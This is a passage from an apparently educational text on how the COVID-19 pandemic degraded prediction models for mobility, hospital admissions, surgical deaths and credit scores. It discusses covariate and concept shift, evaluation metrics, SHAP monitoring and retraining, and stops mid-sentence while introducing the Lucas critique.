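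Gao and colleagues trained the system on data from 25 Tokyo users of Twitter and Foursquare, collected from January to October 2019. They tested it on held-out days from the same months, on the following winter, and on April to October 2020. For the last period, they rebuilt each report from March 2020 data but did not retrain the models. They also tested 50 people whose data was not used in training, and repeated the whole experiment in Osaka.

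The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between generated and real visits. Here it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. It measures how closely the generated days resemble the real ones as a group, so it isn't comparable with top-five accuracy. The table gives the divergence for time and location combined, with the number of test days in brackets.

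| Divergence, time and location | Jan–Oct 2019 | Nov 2019–Feb 2020 | Apr–Oct 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, training users | 0.366 (908) | 0.430 (690) | 0.549 (392) |
| Tokyo, new users | 0.450 (1,345) | 0.514 (795) | 0.606 (541) |
| Osaka, training users | 0.404 (1,186) | 0.515 (466) | 0.510 (689) |
| Osaka, new users | 0.387 (2,804) | 0.515 (1,655) | 0.522 (1,301) |

MotiveMob had a lower divergence than all 13 competing methods in each of these tests, although its lead was small in the pandemic period. The best competing method had a divergence of 0.572 for Tokyo's training users.

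Unlike the five-city study, this one includes an ordinary change of season. Predictions for Tokyo were clearly worse during the pandemic than in the winter before it, but those for Osaka were about the same in both periods, so the pandemic added almost nothing to the ordinary seasonal loss there. The number of test days may explain part of this contrast, since a small sample of real visits is patchy and tends to produce a higher divergence. Check-ins are also a poor record of lockdown, because someone who stays at home all day may not post anything.

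Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The next table shows how much the Tokyo divergence rose without each source of personal information. A larger rise means the source was more useful.

| Rise in divergence without it | Jan–Oct 2019 | Nov 2019–Feb 2020 | Apr–Oct 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, training users | 0.148 | 0.128 | 0.035 |
| Report, new users | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.009 |
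| Last three active days, training users | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.046 |
| Last three active days, new users | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.021 |

The report lost at least three quarters of its value in the pandemic period, even after the update, while the last three active days kept roughly three quarters of theirs. This is probably because the window of recent visits moves forward each day, whereas a report written from March data stayed fixed until October. March also came before the pandemic period, and one month of data shows less of someone's habits than ten.

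Predicting a motive first improved predictions of what people did and when more than predictions of where they went. For new users in the pandemic period, it cut the divergence for time and type of activity by a third, from 0.171 to 0.115. For training users, it cut the divergence by only 14%, about half the 2019 reduction, so motives didn't reliably become more useful when the pandemic disrupted routines.

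None of the tests used the 2019 report for the pandemic period. Running the same models once with the old report and once with the new one would show whether the month of fresh data helped.

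## Predicting hospital admissions and surgical deaths when patients stay away

The restrictions that changed where people travelled also changed who went to hospital. People with minor injuries stopped going to emergency departments, hospitals postponed planned operations, and staff recorded some measurements more often. These changes alter the features a clinical model receives. A new disease alters them too, and most studies of clinical models in 2020 cannot fully separate this biological change from the behavioural ones.

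### Emergency admissions in Southampton

*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts whether adults arriving at Southampton General Hospital's emergency department will be admitted. It makes the prediction at triage, when staff sort patients by urgency, so the hospital could start looking for a bed early. It uses what staff know by then, such as the patient's age, how they arrived, their main complaint, any vital signs taken (breathing rate, pulse and so on) and conditions noted at earlier visits.

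Duckworth and colleagues used data on 82,402 visits between April 2019 and April 2020. They trained an XGBoost model on the first 40,309 visits, then tested it on the next 37,367 and on the 4,726 after the UK's lockdown began on 23 March 2020. Emergency visits nationally were down by 57% that April.

The AUROC fell from 0.856 (95% confidence interval 0.852 to 0.859) to 0.826 (0.814 to 0.837). The intervals don't overlap, so the drop is probably real, but the model lost only 8% of its advantage over guessing. The weekly AUROC was stable until the pandemic and did not drop significantly in the first weeks of March, although the mix of patients had already begun to change. Average precision, another common score, went up.

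### Why one score fell while the other rose

*Precision* is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. *Recall* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR, which average precision estimates) summarises this trade-off. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rate, but its AUPR equals the base rate. An AUPR of 0.2 is therefore no better than chance if 20% of patients have the outcome, but good if 1% do.

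In this invented example, a model gives the correct admission risk for each of three kinds of patient. During lockdown, 400 people with minor injuries stay at home and nothing else changes.

| | Before lockdown | In lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury, 5% admitted | 500 | 100 |
| Unclear, 40% admitted | 300 | 300 |
| Severely ill, 90% admitted | 200 | 200 |
| Overall admission rate | 33% | 51% |
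| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.820 |
| AUPR | 0.745 | 0.776 |

The AUROC falls because most of the missing patients were easy to recognise as people who would go home. The AUPR rises because admissions make up a larger share of the patients who remain. If the hospital flags everyone except those with minor injuries, it flags the same 500 people in both periods, and 200 of them go home. Those 200 false alarms are 30% of the patients who go home before lockdown and 68% of those who go home during it. The model is still exactly right about each kind of patient, so this is pure covariate shift.

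Southampton's results show the same pattern. The admission rate rose, average precision rose with it, and at a recall of 75% the model produced more false alarms among patients who went home. People staying away could therefore explain the whole drop in AUROC, but so could doctors changing whom they admitted, which would be concept shift. Duckworth and colleagues accept that they can't distinguish these explanations using their scores. Comparing actual admission rates among patients with the same features before and during lockdown would help, because those rates don't change in the invented example.

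When the base rate falls, precision falls too. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate more than 5 million people's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Between the December 2016 and December 2020 scores, the outcome rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0% and precision among the top-scoring tenth fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while the AUROC stayed stable.

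Nearly all of that loss follows from the fall in the base rate. The top tenth is always the same size, so it contains fewer true cases when there are fewer overall. If recall had stayed the same, precision would still have fallen to 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues found large shifts in 19 features, many of them counts of office visits, telephone appointments and hospital stays. Refitting the model without the features they linked to the drift didn't reduce the loss, which is what one would expect if the base rate was the main cause.

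They link the decline to the pandemic, but the timing only partly fits. About two thirds of the fall in precision had already appeared in the December 2019 scores, which covered the 90 days ending in March 2020, when the first US lockdowns were just beginning.

### Following features with SHAP values

Duckworth and colleagues also tracked which features their model relied on each week, using SHAP values. Suppose an invented model has two features and predicts an admission risk of 30% on average. For a patient who arrives by ambulance and is breathing fast, it predicts 70%. With only the means of arrival it would predict 50%, and with only the breathing rate 40%. SHAP divides the 40-point difference from the average as follows:

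1. Add the ambulance first and then the breathing rate. The prediction goes from 30% to 50% to 70%, so each feature contributes 20 points.
2. Reverse the order. The prediction goes from 30% to 40% to 70%, so breathing contributes 10 points and the ambulance 30.
3. Average the two orders. The ambulance gets 25 points and breathing 15.
4. Drop any minus signs and divide by the total. The ambulance accounts for 62.5% of the explanation and breathing for 37.5%.
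5. Average these shares over all the patients in a week.

The fourth step matters because sicker patients get more extreme predictions, which would make many features look more important at once.

Around the first lockdown, the shares of breathing rate, means of arrival and a field called the "triage discriminator" rose, while those of the two complaint fields and the number of existing illnesses fell. The hospital recorded vital signs for more of its patients, and fewer people walked in, so arrival by ambulance became more common. The complaint fields became less useful because the hospital at first had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put the specific signs, such as low blood oxygen, in the discriminator. Some of the information had moved from the complaint fields to the discriminator, as heart rate moved to a new code at the Boston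 hospital. When the hospital did add a COVID-19 category, the old model could treat it only as missing information.

SHAP values don't require outcomes, so a hospital can calculate them as soon as it has the features. Duckworth and colleagues suggest using the shares to decide when to retrain, possibly before accuracy drops. The shares changed in March while the weekly AUROC was still within its usual range. But so did the number of visits and the proportion of patients with recorded vital signs, which are much easier to monitor. Unlike those two figures, SHAP values measure how much the model depends on whatever has changed.

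Tracking SHAP shares can also give false alarms. Breathing rate's share had already peaked in December 2019, probably because of flu, even though the model was as accurate as usual then. More basically, SHAP shows how the model uses a feature, not whether that use is still correct. If ambulances began bringing in many people with mild illnesses, means of arrival would still have a large share even though it had become misleading.

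The values of a monitored feature can shift even when patients and their treatment stay the same. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, noticed a shift in the results of one blood test that its hospitalisation model used. A new testing kit had caused it. Without a correction, the predicted risk would have moved by more than one percentage point for about 1% of patients within 18 months.

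### Deaths after surgery in Munich

In two studies from a university hospital in Munich, models use information available before an operation, other than heart surgery, to predict whether the patient will die in hospital afterwards. About 1% of the patients died, both before and during the pandemic, so a change in the death rate can't explain much of any difference in AUPR between the two periods.

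In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) trained an XGBoost model and a neural network on part of a dataset of 107,468 operations from June 2014 to March 2020. They tested both models on the rest of the dataset and on four later periods.

| | Before | Apr–May 2020 | Jun–Sep 2020 | Oct 2020–May 2021 | Jun–Oct 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
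| Operations | 107,468 | 2,251 | 6,504 | 12,112 | 8,042 |
| Deaths | 883 | 22 | 61 | 125 | 65 |
| XGBoost, AUROC | 0.951 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| XGBoost, AUPR | 0.144 | 0.074 | 0.150 | 0.177 | 0.118 |
| Neural network, AUROC | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.958 | 0.899 |
| Neural network, AUPR | 0.187 | 0.074 | 0.160 | 0.193 | 0.145 |

In the first wave, XGBoost's AUPR fell by half, while its AUROC fell by only 0.037. When one patient in 100 dies, precision depends heavily on the few survivors whom the model ranks among the highest-risk patients, but these survivors hardly affect the AUROC. The first wave had only 22 deaths, and the confidence interval for XGBoost's AUROC, 0.871 to 0.957, includes its pre-pandemic score.

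Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, repeated the test with many more models. They used software to build 269 models automatically from operations between 2014 and 2019. On 4,802 operations from January to March 2020, the models had an average AUROC of 0.92 and AUPR of 0.22. On the 2,251 operations of the first wave, the averages fell to 0.87 and 0.07.

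The difference is highly significant in the paper's test, but that test compares models rather than patients. All 269 models were scored on the same 22 deaths, and adding models can't make up for having so few deaths. The starting point also exaggerates the fall, because the models did unusually well in early 2020. Their average AUPR on held-out operations from 2014 to 2019 was 0.12, and measured from that level the loss is 0.05 instead of 0.15.

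### The variables behind the surgical models

Kagerbauer and colleagues took the best model of each type before the pandemic and looked for features that all of them ranked in their top 100. There were eight:

- age
- the number of units of red blood cells ordered for the operation
- C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation
- the number of consultations with other specialists
- the ASA score, an anaesthetist's rating of the patient's general health
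- the reason for admission
- the number of days of treatment before admission
- a measure of blood clotting.

The models that did best in the first wave mostly used different variables from the best pre-pandemic models, or ranked the same ones differently. The best neural network before the pandemic relied mainly on codes for the type of operation, while the best one during the first wave relied more on consultations and laboratory values. Kagerbauer and colleagues take this as a sign of concept shift. Operation codes may well have become less informative once the hospital postponed planned surgery. But the first-wave ranking compared only 22 neural networks on 22 deaths, so a different one could easily have come first by luck.

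Andonov and colleagues found more continuity in which variables mattered most. Age ranked first in all three of their XGBoost models, trained on data up to March 2020, May 2020 and October 2021. When they added the first wave to the training data, CRP replaced consultations in the top three, but consultations returned in the last model.

Kagerbauer and colleagues tried three ways of making the models more robust in advance, and none prevented the decline:

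- *Giving older data less weight.* They multiplied the features by a factor that rose from 1/2040 on the first day to 1 on the last. As described, this shrinks the values themselves, so a 60-year-old treated halfway through the period enters the data as a 30-year-old. The usual method leaves the values alone and makes errors on old cases count less in training, so the result says little about it.
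- *Using only recent data.* They trained on 11,161 operations from the second half of 2019. These models were mostly slightly worse before the pandemic and still declined in the first wave.
- *Rescaling.* They replaced each number x with z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the feature's average and σ its standard deviation. Decision trees, which most of the original models used, depend only on the order of the values, so rescaling a whole dataset hardly affects them. Rescaling each period separately didn't help either.

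### Separating patients, records and the disease

Kagerbauer and colleagues' patient data help to show which changes were sudden.

| | 2014–2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 56 | 56 | 58 |
| Admitted for obstetric care | 19.8% | 19.0% | 24.6% |
| Red blood cells ordered | 27.0% | 30.9% | 37.7% |
| ASA class III (severe illness) | 19.6% | 25.2% | 26.2% |
| ASA score missing | 29.8% | 16.3% | 19.5% |
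| CRP missing | 46.4% | 39.1% | 39.0% |

The first three rows changed most in April, which fits the postponement of planned operations, since births can't be postponed. The last three had mostly changed by the first quarter of 2020, and restrictions affected only the end of that quarter. Andonov and colleagues suggest that anaesthetists recorded the ASA score more often because the pandemic made it seem more important, but these figures suggest an earlier cause. Comparing the first wave with an average of the previous six years makes gradual changes look sudden.

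A change in the outcome that follows a given sign is harder to find. A hospital might admit a patient with mild breathing trouble because of the risk of infection, or send the same patient home because it has no beds. Models that predict admission are especially exposed to such changes because staff decide whom to admit. Models that predict death are less exposed, although decisions about whom to operate on and how to treat them still affect the risk.

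Some of the change in Southampton came from COVID-19 itself, not from patients behaving differently. Signs of a viral infection, such as low blood oxygen, became much more common there. Scoring the models only on patients without COVID-19 would remove much of the disease's direct effect and leave the effects of changes in attendance and hospital practice. The Southampton and Munich researchers do not report such a test.

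Some models kept their accuracy through the pandemic. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two other German hospitals. They trained the models on data from earlier years and tested them on data up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis.

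At one of the hospitals, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, though the share who had sepsis was 1.7% in both years. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it happened because staff entered more observations per patient. The other hospital also recorded more observations per patient, but its alert rate stayed flat. Most of the researchers work for Dedalus, a health software company. They scored the models at the end of each hospital stay, when the record is fullest, which makes the task easier and may hide some of the models' ageing.

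### Recovery and retraining

The University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis-alert model in April 2020 after a change in the hospital's patients caused false alarms, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025). Munich's results suggest that hospitals can sometimes wait for a model's performance to recover. The XGBoost model's AUROC was back to 0.944 without retraining by the second wave, as planned operations resumed.

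Andonov and colleagues also warn against retraining too early. Their second XGBoost model, trained partly on data from the first wave, had an AUROC of 0.907 in the following months, compared with 0.931 for the old model. But the first wave made up only about 2% of the new model's training data. The new model also did worse on its own held-out cases, at 0.923 against 0.951, and nearly all of those cases came from before the pandemic. Something else about the refitting is therefore a more likely cause than the first-wave data. Their advice to run the old and new models side by side for a while is still sensible.

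Updating worked better in Toronto, where Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths within two weeks among patients at seven hospitals (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*). Their monitor detected a shift in April 2020, and a model updated after such shifts did better than one left alone. The best version learned from the latest 60 days of data, so new patients counted for far more than in Munich. The data end in August 2020, too early to show how the updates would have performed once hospitals returned to normal.

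At some hospitals, patient numbers did not return to their old patterns after the pandemic. In *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026), models of patient numbers trained before the pandemic were considerably less accurate afterwards, except for the night shift. Two Australian studies follow admission models for longer. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), Williams, Sinha and colleagues trained a model on visits to a Perth hospital in 2016 and 2017 and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.875, compared with about 0.893 for versions they retrained every three or six months. Adding up a model's predicted risks gives an estimate of the beds needed each day. The original model's estimate was off by an average of 7.4 beds, compared with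 4.0 to 4.5 for the retrained versions.

The worst quarter was early 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave. However, the mix of complaints had differed greatly from the training data since well before the pandemic, with little loss of AUROC. The retrained models also learned from a growing data set, which eventually held more than half a million visits, so some of their advantage probably comes from having more data rather than newer data.

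The decline was clearer at Perth Children's Hospital, which admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data from the year to June 2019 and followed it for five years. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its daily bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6. Performance worsened mostly after January 2022, when the model increasingly underestimated admissions among the children it rated as high-risk. With weekly retraining, the bed error was 1.8 in 2024. Monthly retraining did about as well over the five years, and each round would take about five minutes on the hospital's research computers.

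## Credit scores when the law changes what is reported

From March 2020, a law passed by Congress required US consumer lenders to report many borrowers as up to date even though they had stopped paying. Credit scores depend heavily on those reports. What hospital staff recorded also changed in 2020, but that was because the emergency changed their work.

A *credit score* ranks people by how likely they are to repay. Lenders regularly send each account's balance and payment status to credit bureaus, companies such as Equifax and TransUnion, and a model turns the resulting file into a number. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, explain that the Equifax Risk Score estimates the chance that someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. Higher scores mean lower risk, and scores below 620 count as subprime. The main inputs are payment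 history, the amount owed and *card utilisation*, the share of a credit-card limit in use. Guttman-Kenney (2025), in *Credit Reporting Relief from Natural Disasters*, writes a simple version as

P(Y = 1) = f(βX + γd)

where Y is 1 if the person later falls behind, d is 1 if the person is behind now, X holds everything else in the file, and γ is positive. The model gives a missed payment the same weight whatever the reason for it, and the payment can stay on file for seven years.

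### What section 4021 required

The Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act became law on 27 March 2020. Section 4021 covers *forbearance*, an agreement that lets a borrower reduce or postpone payments for a time. According to the statutory text in NCLC's *Sec. 4021 Credit Protection During COVID-19*, the lender had to report a borrower as "current" if they were up to date beforehand and kept to the agreement. If the account was already late, the lender had to keep reporting it as late. The rule applied from 31 January 2020 until 120 days after the end of the national emergency.

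Other parts of the act determined who got forbearance. Homeowners with federally backed mortgages only had to ask for it, and the government automatically paused payments on its student loans. Car lenders and card companies could decide whether to grant it, but the reporting rule applied once they agreed.

In an invented example, a borrower with a federally backed mortgage and a perfect record loses her job in April 2020, asks for forbearance and stops paying. Before the act, her lender could have reported her as 30 days late in May, 60 in June and 90 in July. Under section 4021, the lender reports her as "current" every month. Her neighbour, who has the same mortgage, keeps his job and pays in full, and his lender also reports him as "current". When they both apply for a car loan a year later, d is 0 for each of them.

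The next table extends the invented example to 1,000 borrowers. Normally 100 of them miss payments, and half of those later default, compared with 5% of the rest. Under the rule, 60 of the 100 get forbearance before they miss a payment. The example assumes that forbearance doesn't change anyone's chance of defaulting later.

| Out of 1,000 borrowers | Ordinary reporting | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
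| Recorded as late | 100 | 40 |
| Late, and later default | 50 | 20 |
| Recorded as never late | 900 | 960 |
| Never late, and later default | 45 | 75 |

A late mark still means a 50% risk of default, but the risk for people with a clean record rises from 5% to 7.8%. The AUROC of this one feature falls from 0.74 to 0.59, because most future defaulters now have clean records.

The Boston hospital's duplicate codes could be merged. It is harder to separate people who are paying their mortgage from people who have stopped when both are reported under the same code. Some differences remain in the data, such as a mortgage balance that falls each month only if the borrower is paying. Kowalik and colleagues used the balances to find people who had stopped paying, because the comment codes that mark forbearance are optional and incomplete.

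### Why scores rose during a recession

Unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, yet the average household score, which had been flat at about 712, rose seven points between March and September. Scores rose 16 points at the 5th percentile and three at the 75th.

In *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, a Federal Reserve note from April 2021, Goodman, Li and colleagues attribute the faster rise in scores largely to forbearance. Among the lowest-scoring quarter of borrowers, late payments fell most on mortgages and student loans, the two types for which the law required forbearance. Late payments on cards and car loans gradually rose again later in the year, as some lenders ended voluntary forbearance. They conclude that recent payment history had "likely" become a less reliable sign of risk. They infer this from the pattern of late payments and don't test whether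 scores predicted defaults less well.

Kowalik and colleagues at the Boston Fed give a different explanation for the rise in scores. They found that a ten-percentage-point fall in card utilisation was associated with a nine-point rise in the score. On that basis, lower utilisation explains about 30% of the rise for the lowest-scoring tenth of households and 40–45% for the rest. People had fewer ways to spend money, and government payments helped some reduce their debts.

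Among households that stopped paying their mortgages, a first missed quarter lowered credit scores by 11 to 14 points in 2019 and by about one point in 2020, when forbearance protected them. But fewer than 2% of households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying, so the protection had little effect on the average score. It rose by 4.4 points between March and June 2020, and would have risen by 4.1 without the protection.

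Their calculation leaves out student loans, which is a serious gap. In early 2020, 14.4% of the country's 44.6 million student borrowers were at least 90 days late or in default, according to *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. That is about 6.4 million people, or 3% of everyone with a credit file. During the payment pause, the share of student debt reported as late fell below 1%. When the late marks returned in 2025, low-scoring borrowers lost an average of 74 points. If clearing a mark had raised a score by the same amount, the national average would have gained about two points. The true figure is probably lower, because earlier missed payments could still count against these borrowers. But forbearance may well have contributed more than the Boston estimate implies, and card utilisation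 explains less than half of the rise in any case.

The two explanations have different implications for later defaults. If forbearance raised scores, the extra defaults should come mainly from people whom lenders excused from paying. Their missed payments never enter the file, so their scores stay too high until they miss a payment that lenders report. If lower card debt raised scores, the error should partly correct itself, because bureaus update balances regularly and scores fall when people borrow more again. Lenders would still lose money on loans they approved while balances were temporarily low. Scores should fall once support ends under either explanation, so a later fall doesn't show which is right.

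### Who took forbearance and who kept paying

In a 2021 Brookings paper, *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19*, Piskorski, Seru and colleagues followed more than 20 million credit files from March 2020 to May 2021. From these, they estimated that 72 million people nationwide entered forbearance on 147 million loans. These borrowers had an average credit score of 670, compared with 711 for everyone with a file. People with low scores were more than four times as likely to be in mortgage forbearance as those with excellent ones.

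| | Mortgages | Car loans | Cards and other revolving credit | Student loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever in forbearance | 9.5% | 10.5% | 4.6% | 93.0% |
| Kept paying while in forbearance | 25.5% | 23.0% | 18.6% | 3.8% |

About a quarter of the mortgage borrowers in forbearance kept paying, apparently because they wanted it only in case they needed it later. A lender that treated every forbearance code as a hidden missed payment would have misjudged these borrowers. For student loans the code was almost useless because nearly everybody had it, so payment status no longer varied between people, just as staying home didn't in the invented lockdown example.

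The relief also changed the outcome that credit models are trained to predict. Piskorski and colleagues used past links between unemployment, house prices and default to estimate that 6.85% of mortgages should have been late in April 2020. The actual rate stayed below 2% from May onwards. Forbearance was widespread enough to account for the gap, though unemployment benefits and other payments helped too. Heavily indebted people rarely fell behind in those months despite the deep recession, so a model trained on that data would underestimate their risk in a recession without such support.

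### How much prediction depends on late payments

Guttman-Kenney's study offers the most direct estimate of what a model loses when late payments disappear from its data. It concerns *disaster flags*, comment codes that a lender can add to an account after a hurricane, wildfire or similar event. Between 2015 and 2024, 68 million Americans had at least one. Of the two main commercial credit scores, VantageScore ignores late payments on an account while it is flagged, and FICO treats flagged accounts like any others.

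The flags themselves hid almost no late payments, because only 0.03% of late payments had one. They also did not help people borrow. Guttman-Kenney compared people in the same small area whose flags appeared a month apart, and found that a flag raised the VantageScore by 1.5 points on average but reduced the number of new accounts by 14%, possibly because some lenders took it as a warning.

The study then simulates a broader policy that hides late payments for everyone in a disaster area. It works as follows:

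1. Take the credit files of 23.3 million people in October 2017, and record who fell at least 90 days behind on a new debt in the next two years. About 17% did.
2. Find every late payment that occurred within three, six or twelve months of a federally declared disaster in the person's county.
3. Change those payments to "not late". One version, modelled on the CARES Act, hides only a status that got worse during the disaster period, and shows it again if the account is still late afterwards. A stricter version keeps it hidden.
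4. Train an XGBoost model on 70% of the people and test it on the rest, then compare its AUROC with that of a model that sees everything.

| Late payments hidden | Share of all late payments | Fall in AUROC | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARES version, 3 months | 2.3% | 0.12% | 0.3% |
| CARES version, 12 months | 11.4% | 0.32% | 0.7% |
| Stricter version, 3 months | 10.3% | 0.22% | 0.5% |
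| Stricter version, 12 months | 32.6% | 0.51% | 1.2% |
| All late payments | 100% | 1.05% | 2.4% |

The last column follows from the full model's AUROC of 0.890. With every late payment removed, the AUROC is still 0.881, because the model has 171 other features, such as card balances and the number of accounts, and people who miss payments usually show other signs of financial trouble.

These small losses probably don't carry over to the CARES Act. Guttman-Kenney retrained the model for each version, so it could adjust its weights to the missing information, but lenders in 2020 had scores built before the rule. In the invented example, such a score would still assign clean records a 5% risk after the true risk had risen to 7.8%, an error that the AUROC doesn't measure.

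The other features also kept their usual meaning in the simulation. In 2020, card utilisation changed at the same time as payment history, so the model's best substitute for the hidden information was less reliable too. People in the simulated disaster areas had expected missed payments to count against them, but people who know about a national programme may not, and this could change who stops paying.

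The length of the programme also matters. The simulation hides at most a year of new late payments after each disaster, while the federal pause on student-loan payments lasted 43 months. Guttman-Kenney used data from before the pandemic because missing reports during it would have affected both the features and the outcome. The study is therefore good evidence that a retrained model can work without many late-payment records in ordinary times, but not that existing scores stayed accurate in 2020.

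### Default rates for loans made in 2021 and 2022

VantageScore argues in *The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”* that scores remained sound. The company took people scored in September 2020 and followed them through 2022. For a given score, their default rate was rising but still below the rates for people scored in 2017 and 2018. VantageScore sells the score it is defending, and it chose a favourable period. Mortgage forbearance continued for much of that period and the student-loan pause for all of it, so many missed payments could not count as defaults.

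People who opened credit cards or took out personal loans in mid-2021 fell behind as often as earlier borrowers with scores 25 points lower, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*. A lender that approved these borrowers at 650 was therefore taking on roughly the risk it had once associated with 625. For car loans, the difference was 10 points. Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion study* similarly describes people with high scores repaying less reliably than expected, though TransUnion also sells credit data.

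Hidden missed payments are only one possible reason. Inflation and rising interest rates strained budgets after 2021, and people with a given score default more often in bad times even when reporting is normal. Lenders also relaxed their standards for a while. *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?*, another Boston Fed paper, finds that people who opened cards in 2021 and 2022 had lower scores than people who opened them shortly before the pandemic. Lower scores could explain a higher overall default rate, but not a higher rate among people with the same score.

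In *The Role of Credit Scores*, Sánchez and Mori (2023) studied people whose scores had recently climbed above 600. Since the pandemic, this group's rate of late card payments has been further above the national rate than it was before. Sánchez and Mori call this "suggestive evidence" that people whose scores rose during the pandemic were financially weaker than those whose scores rose earlier. A better test would compare people whose scores had risen with people who had been at the same score all along, because the national rate includes people with scores of 800.

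Most of the upward movement in credit scores was ordinary. *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), reports that 43% of people with subprime scores moved up at least one tier during the pandemic, compared with 37% in the preceding ten years.

Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, show how borrowers' movement between score groups distorts default rates. The share of borrowers with subprime scores fell from about 23% to 18% during the pandemic. If the safest fifth of a group leaves, the average risk of those who remain rises even though nobody's risk has changed. Driscoll and colleagues therefore calculated how much debt was at least 30 days late in the third quarter of 2023 twice, first with recent scores and then with each person's score from the end of 2019.

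| Third quarter of 2023 | Recent scores | 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Car loans: subprime share of debt | 16.9% | 24.0% |
| Car loans: subprime debt that was late | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| Cards: subprime share of debt | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| Cards: subprime debt that was late | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Cards: near-prime debt (620–719) that was late | 5.3% | 4.4% |

The apparent rise in the late share of subprime car debt, from about 12% at the end of 2019 to 15.2%, disappears when borrowers are grouped by their 2019 scores. Overall, 3.5% of car debt was late whichever scores one uses.

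The same figures show that recent scores still ranked people well. Borrowers with subprime recent scores owed about 74% of all late car debt, and those with subprime 2019 scores owed 72%, although the first group was much smaller. On cards, each group owed 36% of the late debt. Recent scores should do better simply because they are newer, so these results don't rule out some loss of information, but they do suggest that the pandemic affected calibration more than ranking. The higher rate among near-prime card users could be because some people had moved up without becoming safer, though weaker borrowers slipping down from the prime group would have the same effect.

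### Student loans return to credit files

Student loans were the last to return to normal reporting. Payments resumed in October 2023, but the government kept missed payments out of credit files for another year. While payments were paused, the label "current" covered borrowers who had no payment due. During the extra year, it also covered borrowers who missed a payment.

The missed payments appeared in the first quarter of 2025, when the share of student debt reported as seriously late rose from under 1% to nearly 8%. Liberty Street Economics gives the average change in credit score for the 5.6 million people who were newly late.

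| Score at the end of 2024 | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
| 620–719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
| 720 or above | 0.4 million | −177 |

The drops don't measure how wrong the earlier scores were, because a newly reported missed payment lowers anyone's score. But a lender who saw a score of 700 in late 2024 could not have known that the applicant was already months behind on a student loan. Before the drops, 2.4 million people had scores high enough that many would have qualified for new credit.

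Other borrowers already looked risky. A federal student loan goes into default after 270 days without payment, so new defaults began appearing in late 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) counts about 3.6 million in two quarters. These borrowers' average score was 567 in the third quarter of 2024, before any of the missed payments were on file, and fell to 476 by the end of 2025. By early 2026, 56% of those with credit cards were behind on a card. This fits Guttman-Kenney's finding that other features can replace much of the information lost when a late payment is hidden. Their pre-pandemic records would have helped less, since only about a quarter of these borrowers were behind on student loans in 2019.

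The initial surge has since slowed. In the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student debt was at least 90 days late, but the rate at which loans newly became seriously late had fallen from 14.26% to 7.72% (Farrington, 2026, *New York Fed*). About 5% of all household debt was in some form of trouble. *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026) describes that share as consistent with conditions before the pandemic. The number of people in default on federal student loans was still growing in June, when it passed 9.3 million (Blake, 2026, *Student loan delinquency is hitting older borrowers hardest*). Another seven million borrowers, whose repayment plan has ended, had not started paying again when the New York Fed published its count in May.

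The gap in the records will outlast the programmes that caused it. A scoring model that looks back seven years will cover months with unreported student-loan payments until October 2031. Training a new model also requires two years of outcomes after the date of the features, so a training set with complete student-loan histories won't be available until late 2033. Until then, a clean student-loan record from before late 2024 may mean that the borrower paid, owed nothing or missed payments that nobody reported.

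## Shopping, house prices and income when prices move

The CARES Act changed what lenders wrote in credit files. A new policy can also make a model unreliable when all its records are accurate, because people change their behaviour in response. The economist Robert Lucas set out this argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

### The Lucas critique

Economists at the time used large statistical models to compare the effects of different policies. In simplified form, such a model is

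y′ = F(y, x, θ, ε)

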